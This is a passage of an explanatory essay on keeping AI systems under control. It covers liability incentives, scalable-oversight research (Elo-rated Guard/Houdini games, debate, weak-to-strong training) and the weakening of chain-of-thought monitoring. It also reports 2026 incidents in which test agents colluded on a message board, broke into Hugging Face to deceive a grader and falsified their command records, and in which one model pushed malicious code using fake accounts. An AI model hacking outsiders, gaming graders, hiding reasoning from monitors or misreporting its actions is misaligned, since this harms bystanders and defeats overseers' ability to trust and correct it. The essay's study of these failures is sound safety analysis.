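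But Muse's popularity is a poor sign that it deserved its users' trust. It had more than 10 million downloads by then, making it one of the fastest-growing apps on record, but its users had little to judge it by besides Meta's description of it as secure and private. Downloads show how much people trust a product, which they can do before anyone has good evidence that they should. This isn't a decisive test of Zuckerberg's argument, though, because ten million people over two months is far fewer than the billions of careful users he has in mind.

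Social media has had a much longer test. The states that sued Meta alleged that it had designed its platforms to addict young users. If they were right, many people kept using the platforms partly because of a feature that harmed them, which rewarded the company for working against its customers' interests, and it took a lawsuit to make the company pay.

Hidden misalignment is even harder for customers to punish. They see what an agent does for them, but not what it would do with more power or in a situation that hasn't come up. An agent that behaves well whenever someone is watching would please its customers for the same reason it would pass its tests. The newest models often have no customers yet, because developers use them internally first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had no customers who could have stopped buying them.

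### Harm to people who bought nothing

Muse sent one Meta employee an unrequested message with the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Muse has also made up information about purchases, so the balances may have been fictitious. But if they were real, the person harmed was not part of the conversation and has probably never heard about it.

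The woman who wrote to her sister on Signal had not chosen to let Muse read her message either. Krištopaitytė (2026) points out in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add to what the agent remembers about their friends, family and contacts. Customers may well like an agent that remembers their friends, so they have little reason to leave on their friends' behalf.

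Liability is the usual remedy for harm to outsiders, since it makes a company pay people who were never its customers. But victims have to discover the harm, trace it to a company and, in most cases, prove the company was careless. If only one harm in ten leads to full compensation, the company can expect to pay ten cents for each dollar of damage it does.

It is also less clear who should answer for harm caused by open-weight models. On the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer (Fortune, 2026). If a stranger removes the safeguards from a downloaded copy and runs it unchecked, Meta cannot switch that copy off, and a court would have to decide how much of the damage was Meta's fault.

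### Losses larger than the company

A company cannot pay out more than it has. If an accident would cause damage $H$ with probability $p$, and the company's assets are worth $A$, its expected bill is at most

$$p \cdot \min(H, A).$$

For damage greater than $A$, making the accident worse no longer increases the bill.

According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus lays out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warns investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Suppose a company worth $2 trillion could cause a $20 trillion accident, and a safety measure would cut the chance of that accident by a tenth of a percentage point. The measure would be worth $20 billion to society but only $2 billion to the company. If it costs $5 billion, a company that considers only its own expected losses will skip it.

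In the case that worries MIRI most, everyone would die, so no court could hear the claim. The risk to their own lives gives executives a motive for caution that the formula leaves out, but that motive is weaker if each of them believes the accident will happen at another company.

Supporters of liability can reply that legislators could extend it. Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm their systems do, whether or not anyone can prove carelessness. Courts could award extra damages after a near miss, so that a company pays for taking a risk before that risk leads to disaster. Compulsory insurance would provide more money than the company has, and insurers would have reason to inspect their clients and charge careless ones more. Liability also appeals to opponents of heavy restrictions, such as Kapoor and Narayanan.

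Nuclear power is a partial precedent. US reactor operators must carry private insurance, and if an accident at one reactor exceeds that cover, all of them contribute to the cost. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But Congress has capped the operators' total liability, so the public still bears the risk of the worst accidents.

Insurance for AI would be harder to price than car insurance, because car insurers can draw on millions of past accidents and nobody has data on AI catastrophes. An insurer that underestimates the risk could go bankrupt along with its client. Insurers might refuse to cover the largest losses, which matter most here.

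Extended liability would also need laws that bind every developer, so it goes well beyond asking each company to police itself. Zuckerberg could still accept it without contradicting himself, since it puts a price on risk and lets each company choose its own speed. But the price would have to be roughly right, and a company that underestimated its own risk would still develop AI too fast.

### What the Muse delay demonstrates

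Meta's delay, like those at Anthropic and OpenAI, is evidence that a company in a competitive market can hold back on its own, in this case for several months. In his August essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead in AI models "incredibly valuable", so the wait may have been a real sacrifice. The size of that sacrifice depends on how close Muse was to being ready, and there is little evidence of that besides Meta's own account.

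But Meta delayed the release of a consumer product, not the training of a more capable model. A leak of private messages or bank details would have hurt Meta's customers and its reputation almost at once, so the company had an unusually strong commercial incentive to wait. The delay is therefore weak evidence that a company would wait because of a fault its customers might never notice, while a rival was about to overtake it.

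The incentive also seems to have weakened as the launch approached. Meta's engineers were still fixing serious security flaws in the last weeks before the launch. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) cites a source inside the company who felt that the fixes were not supposed to delay it. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. If the source is right, Meta was willing to wait several months for safety but unwilling to wait a few more weeks once the launch was close.

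## Can weaker overseers supervise stronger systems?

All the proposals for keeping control rely on someone noticing when a system goes wrong. Pachocki's safety bar needs auditors, and Zuckerberg's market needs customers who can tell when an agent is working against them. If the system is better than these people at the work they are checking, they may miss its most serious faults. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways to let weaker overseers reliably supervise stronger systems. They can't yet experiment on a superintelligence, so they usually have a weak model or a non-expert play the overseer and a stronger model play the system.

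### Why checking can be easier than doing

Overseers can supervise work they couldn't do themselves if checking it is easier than doing it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can check that 83 × 97 is an answer. The check works just as well if the answer came from someone dishonest or much cleverer than the checker.

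Mathematical proofs are the best case for weaker overseers. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, a program tests every step against fixed rules and accepts the proof only if all the steps follow, so the proof's length and its author's motives make no difference. People still have to confirm that the theorem's statement means what they think it means, since a proof of an easier theorem with similar wording would also pass. But reading one statement is usually far easier than following a proof thousands of lines long.

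Open-ended research is much harder to check. Suppose an AI system works for a month and concludes that a certain protein is the best target for a new drug. A reviewer can repeat the calculations, but also has to judge whether the system considered the right alternatives and reported the results that count against its conclusion. That takes roughly the expertise needed to do the research, and it may be ten years before anyone knows whether the drug works. Hiding a flaw can also be easier than finding one, since a saboteur can make a 10,000-line program fail with one bad line and the reviewer has to check every line.

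Developers also need some way to score the work they reward in training, which is probably why Pachocki sees easily measured skills improving fastest.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person accept a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If each check passes a false claim at most half the time and the checks are independent, a false claim will pass 20 of them less than once in a million tries. The model's eloquence then has no effect on whether its answer is accepted. But someone has to come up with the checks, and it is hard to think of 20 independent ones for a research plan.

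In some tasks, an overseer only has to recognise danger. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask, while its overseer chooses whether to trust it or step in. In one simulation, the agent's usual route across a grid ran through lava. The overseer did not know where the agent was going and could only replace a dangerous step with a random safe one. The two still learned to cooperate, and the agent completed its task without entering the lava.

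However, the overseer in this game can step in only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati designed it this way to study what makes an agent defer. Like the off-switch game, it shows that a less able overseer can keep a system safe if the system is willing to defer, but it provides no protection against an unwilling one.

### Rating the two sides

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch or stop the other player, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with something. Language models play both roles against one another. The results give each model one Elo rating as a Guard, $E_G$, and another as a Houdini, $E_H$. The Guard's chance of winning is

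$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

which is the formula that predicts Carlsen's results against Stockfish. For a Guard rated 200 points below the Houdini, $10^{200/400}$ is about 3.16, so the chance of winning is 1/4.16, or about 24%. For a Guard rated 400 points below, it is 1/11, or about 9%.

These are ratings at one particular game, and a system that is 400 points better in general may be much less than 400 points better at escaping oversight. Engels and colleagues therefore also need a measure of general ability. They use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and assume that skill at a game depends on general ability $g$ as follows:

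$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A player whose general ability is below $g_1$ is too weak to play the game at all. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill at the game. Above $g_2$, more ability makes no difference, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw.

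Engels and colleagues first tried this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then reaches 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose. As expected, the models' ratings rose with general ability until the models found the best strategy, and then levelled off.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that trained people already perform close to the limit in many areas. In terms of the upper plateau, this would mean that people are near $g_2$. Where Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even a superintelligence would have little advantage over people.

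### Chains of overseers

Developers might be able to supervise a much stronger system in stages. A trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one and, if that goes well, the stronger system becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each step is easier than supervising the strongest system directly, but every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain works is the product of the probabilities for each step.

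Suppose the strongest system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. The game favours the overseer by 400 points when the two players are equally able. If the first overseer supervises the strongest system directly, it is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. The chain most likely to succeed has four steps of 200 points each. The overseer is 200 points ahead at every step and wins 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds about 33% of the time ($0.76^4$).

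If the game favours neither side, a chain of overseers is less likely to succeed than direct oversight. Direct oversight across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps lowers this to about 6%, because each step succeeds 24% of the time and both must succeed ($0.24^2$).

Engels and colleagues then estimated how well the best chain would do in four games. In Mafia, a party game, players try to work out which of them is secretly an enemy. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates and decides who wins.

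| Game | Overseer's task | Who gained from greater general ability | Chained success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | The judge, but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find one secret enemy in a group of six | Both sides, but overseers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | Both sides, but attackers more | 10.0% |
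| Wargames | Stop a role-played AI from escaping | The monitor, but hardly the escaping AI | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks better than it is because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random players in the other games almost never win. At this gap, oversight by debate is hardly better than guessing.

Debate does have one advantage, which is that the two debaters work against each other, so extra persuasiveness helps both the liar and the truth-teller. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, the attackers' advantage was also smaller than it sounds, because more capable models produced more working programs with flaws but did not hide the flaws any better.

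All these percentages are extrapolations, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart and no game had a gap of 400. The flaws in the programs were often obvious to people. A model that acts out an escape in a story may be much better or worse at actually escaping. The debates assume the two debaters won't cooperate to deceive the judge. The chains assume each step is independent, but a system that fools its overseer at the second step will presumably be a bad overseer at the third.

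The games pit the overseer against a system that is trying to get past it, so a 10% success rate would mean a 90% chance of losing control only if a real system were certain to try. If there were a 5% chance that it would try, the risk would be 90% of that, or 4.5%, which is still far too high. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention a US goal that a nuclear reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

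The risk also recurs with every new generation of systems. If each generation brings a probability $p$ of permanently losing control and a new one arrives every $\tau$ years, the chance of still having control falls to one half after

$$t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

At $p = 10\%$, this takes between six and seven generations. Slowing down lengthens $\tau$, so people keep control for more years, but it improves each generation's odds only if they use the extra time to lower $p$.

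### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another approach is to train a strong system on a weak overseer's judgments and hope that it does better than the overseer. Burns and colleagues tried this in 2023. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers first train a small model on correct answers to make the teacher. Then they train a large model, the student, on the teacher's answers, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could have done with a perfect teacher. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

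$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

Suppose a weak teacher gets 60% of answers right, a stronger student trained on the teacher's answers gets 80%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers gets 90%. The student has recovered two thirds of the gap between the teacher and the copy. Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4-level student taught by a far weaker GPT-2-level teacher could recover a substantial part of the gap, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026).

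This is surprising, because the training rewards the student for copying the teacher. The likely explanation is that the student already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the teacher's answers mainly indicate which task to do. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites a theory in which the student does better when it is unable to fit the teacher's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the general form of such results:

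$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{misfit} - \varepsilon).$$

The misfit measures how much the student's answers differ from the teacher's, and $\varepsilon$ is a correction term. Under the theory's conditions, when the student's answers differ a lot from the teacher's, they differ mostly where the teacher is wrong.

The gain can be large. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study a simplified type of neural network in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so if the teacher's error falls to a tenth of what it was, the student's can fall to a hundredth. They also identify conditions under which the student does not improve on its teacher.

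Random mistakes are the easy case, since they follow no pattern the student could learn. But people's mistakes often follow a pattern; they may consistently prefer flattering answers, for example, or overlook the same sort of error in code. A capable student can learn such a pattern and give the answer the teacher would approve of. The misfit between them then falls towards zero, and the guaranteed gain disappears.

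Success would also be hard to measure on work beyond human ability, because researchers can calculate the recovered share only if they have correct answers to compare with, and nobody has those for such work. These experiments support some optimism about the method, but developers would have to use it on superhuman work without directly knowing how well it was working.

### Debate before a weaker judge

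Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 to make difficult work easier to check. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Suppose a dishonest system presents an argument with 1,024 steps, one of them wrong. The judge can't check them all, but the honest debater can point to the half that contains the error, then to the half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

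Debate works if the honest debater can find the error in an opponent's argument. A dishonest debater might present an argument so tangled that neither side can tell where it goes wrong, which researchers call the obfuscated argument problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a partial solution in 2025. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that in their version of debate, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent.

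*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler version with a stronger guarantee, but it still covers only "sufficiently stable" problems, roughly those where small errors in the judgments behind an answer do not overturn it. The paper also proves that, in a precise sense, no version can do better without further assumptions about how human judgments are structured.

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read a text. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that, without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Hiding a text is an imperfect stand-in for superior intelligence, because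 the judge could have answered well after reading it.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that consultancy can look artificially weak in this comparison if the consultant has to defend an answer it would not otherwise endorse.

Carro and colleagues ran a newer test with 507 human judges. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers withheld no information, so the judges' only disadvantage was their own lack of knowledge. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy.

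This result is modestly encouraging for human oversight. The participants started out less accurate than a coin toss, because many held a mistaken belief about the topic, and ended up only somewhat more accurate than one. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily have been due to chance.

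Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve than people did. Still, the result is a problem for developers, who would need AI judges because people could not read the millions of debates that training might require.

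Adding more AI judges did not significantly help either. In panels of similar judges, those who started out right but in the minority changed their answers more often than those who started out wrong. More diverse panels reversed this pattern, which supports the point that reviewers need different blind spots.

Developers could also use debate in training by rewarding a model when it persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues summarize two such experiments from 2026. Wells and colleagues improved models' mathematical reasoning with a weaker AI judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that training by debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on feedback from another AI model. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

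### Reading the model's reasoning

In reasoning monitoring, the overseer reads a model's written reasoning in addition to its answers and arguments. If the model writes that it cannot solve a problem and will make the test pass some other way, a monitor can flag this even if it could not solve the problem itself.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. Current language models can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so they have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. They are also bad at keeping things out of that text, even when instructed to.

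Monitoring a model's reasoning is probably the clearest practical success of using weaker systems to oversee stronger ones. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking on programming tasks. Reading the model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

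Whether the method works depends on how developers train the model. Pachocki explains that if training rewards only the results of reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of the text. If developers also penalize what the text contains, the model may learn to leave out the evidence. For this reason, OpenAI has tried not to supervise its models' reasoning during training. It hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from users mainly to avoid pressure to clean it up. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, recommended further research on the method but warned that it lets some misbehavior go unnoticed.

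Google accidentally provided a clear example in a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end.

Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts appeared 26% more often in the solutions. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. If those signs track the real number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

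This was one small run that did not produce a released model. But Google also had a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause.

Accidentally grading a model's reasoning need not ruin the model. OpenAI also found that it had done this to some models, and concluded that it was unlikely to have had substantial effects. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found this evidence mostly reassuring and said it removed about 80% of the extra worry. The damage probably depends on how strong the training pressure is and how long it lasts.

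### Why reasoning monitoring is getting weaker

OpenAI's assessments became less optimistic during 2026. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warned that monitorability might not survive changes in training or continued scaling. In March 2026, OpenAI presented models' poor control over their own reasoning as good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

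By September, OpenAI was reporting that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's documentation called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Pachocki gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing any reasoning down.

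A model that is harder to monitor does not necessarily behave worse. Pachocki considers Astra significantly better aligned than Sol, but OpenAI now has a weaker tool for confirming this. OpenAI has responded partly by monitoring Astra for misalignment whenever outside customers let it use tools, which takes significant computing power.

Developers can also miss such changes because they have no test for them. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

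The most worrying evidence suggests that progress itself causes the decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that predicted text better after pretraining also reasoned better without writing anything down. Later training, and training on text from other models, could improve their control over what they wrote. Both measures are imperfect guides to how well a monitor will do, but OpenAI concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

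Pachocki hopes to combine reading a model's reasoning with monitors that directly access its internal activity and so would not depend on what it writes. He still expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

The November result also bears on OpenAI's proposed cap on the capability gap, whose first threshold depends on whether people can still monitor the models. Because lower perplexity was associated with better unwritten reasoning, the perplexity score that Pachocki suggested for pacing may give early warning of a decline in reasoning monitoring. But OpenAI describes a gradual trend, with no particular point at which monitoring fails. Developers or regulators would still have to decide how much of their ability to monitor they can safely lose before training a model that would cause that loss.

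## What the incidents of 2026 show about control

Most experiments on oversight are games with no real consequences if the overseer loses. In July 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation. Investigators later read what the agents had written as they worked. These incidents are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show which of the four powers people lost and how they got them back.

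### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone in.

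Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an evaluation nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes how agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The agents found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server they downloaded software from. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

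Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed a grader would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to learn how the grader worked in order to deceive it. Some of them thought private data on Hugging Face might contain clues. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon the agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 took part, and they copied private database records. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to understand the grader rather than to steal answers.

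OpenAI had never switched on such a grader. The agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Something external probably shut them down, but the investigators do not know what. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, about two days after the agents first got in.

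OpenAI took longer to regain control of its own systems. An agent gained administrator access to the software server on 26 June, but OpenAI began investigating only after the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July. It paused some evaluations, dealt with the flaw that had given the agents this access, wiped the server and allowed testing to restart on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again by the following afternoon. According to OpenAI, they compromised more of its infrastructure between 13 and 19 July.

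### Which powers failed at OpenAI

Recognising that the attack was wrong took no special ability. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. They joined in anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

OpenAI had the means to detect the attack but seems not to have used them in time. The agents wrote openly about the message board and their plans, so a monitor reading their reasoning could probably have raised the alarm on the first night. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but they did not seem to care about disguising their reasoning. Whenever they explained the tampering, they were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. This is good news for monitoring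 models' reasoning, at least for models that still reason this openly.

The records of actions were less reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the method, but they acknowledge that more careful tampering would have been harder to detect.

It was also hard to find out what had happened. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the attackers were copies of that same model. It made errors that a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided, and it often adopted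 the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description, and its summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them.

The people in this case had better judgment than the AI, but they relied on it because there was too much material to handle without it. Their difficulty was Wiener's problem of time scales rather than a problem of intelligence.

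The clearest failure of control was in correcting the agents. OpenAI discovered that its server was being misused and repaired it, but the agents it restarted were just as inclined to cheat and soon found another way to communicate. Stopping the agents worked whenever somebody did it. After Hugging Face cut off access, one of the remaining agents considered creating a new credential and then decided to wait, while another supposed that the service was overloaded. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the internal model. We can't infer much from this about whether agents would resist being shut down, because most of them had no warning and so no chance to resist.

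Poor test design clearly contributed. The impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, and the shared server let them meet. OpenAI had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers for cyber misuse, which would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

The agents broke into a real company during a badly designed test, but weaker agents in the same test would have swapped tips and failed. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the rest.

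A company's directors usually count on some employees refusing to join in a fraud. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI's incident did less damage but is harder to attribute to the test. The institute asked agents to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access, which was its normal practice at the time, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute as saying that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

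UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

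Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute's security team learned something was wrong on 28 July, when it saw data leaving the test system through Tor, an anonymity network. It published a first report a week later. Its overseers therefore could not know what the agents were doing at the time. The maintainer, who had no part in the test, assessed the malicious code and stopped it. If the maintainer had been busier or more trusting, people might have had to track down every copy of the code.

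The institute accepts that its choices "enabled the behaviour" to some degree, but all the models were taking the same test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. That leaves only one such run among the other models' 79, or about 1%. Open internet access can explain why an attack was possible, but not most of that difference. Some of the other models may have been less able to attack anyone, though at least GPT-5.6 Sol had already taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

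### What the replays found

UK AISI replayed the scenario in a simulation, changing the details to test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought everything in the test was make-believe. Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often described attacking as harmful when asked separately.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on these experiments, found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. This happened to be true in the replays, but in July the model had reasoned the same way about a real maintainer. Since it reached the same convenient conclusion in both cases, it wasn't really checking whether anyone would be harmed.

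This is also a problem for monitoring agents' reasoning. A monitor can easily flag an agent that writes that its attack is out of scope, but it may well accept an agent's claim that its target isn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models.

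The replays also bear on people's ability to correct an agent. One of the simplest ways to do that is to give it a fact that should change its mind, and that didn't work here.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. With invented numbers, suppose that a model attacks in 10% of the runs it recognises as tests and in 50% of the others. If it recognises 40% of the runs, it will attack in 34% of them overall. If a newer version recognises 80%, its attack rate will fall to 18%, though it would be exactly as dangerous outside a test. (Recognising a test could also make attacks more likely, as it perhaps did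 for Mythos 5, if the model concludes that nobody real is involved.)

So the lower attack rate is encouraging, but nobody can yet say how much of it would carry over to real use.

### Security lapses or a warning

Many people in the industry first treated the year's incidents as security lapses. LeCun blamed badly built test environments, and Anthropic gave a similar explanation for four other cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. All four happened in tests built by one partner company. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of this, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later backed away from the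 letter, and Amodei has agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

The case for calling the incidents lapses is reasonably strong. The safeguards that come with public models were off, and ordinary precautions would have kept the agents away from strangers. UK AISI has since added real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to its tests. On this view, the incidents are not a reason to slow AI development.

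Amodei concluded from the attack on Hugging Face that a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could do catastrophic damage. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

The two readings are compatible, because a misaligned agent needs a security lapse to reach anyone. Better containment would have prevented the harm in July, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents were willing to do, and Mythos 5's replays are fairly direct evidence of that willingness. UK AISI says both that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave and that alignment failures contributed to the incident. The readings differ on whether containment will hold against more capable agents. The July events can't settle this, because OpenAI and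 UK AISI had left gaps that the agents at the time could already get through.

Amodei's reading also assumes that greater ability would make the same motive more destructive. In this case it might have made it less so, because a cleverer group could have worked out that there was no grader to deceive, submitted its flags and left Hugging Face alone. But agents that want a high score generally benefit from more computers, information and access to whatever measures the score, and a more capable group could take more of all three, so it would be unwise to count on greater ability making cheating harmless.

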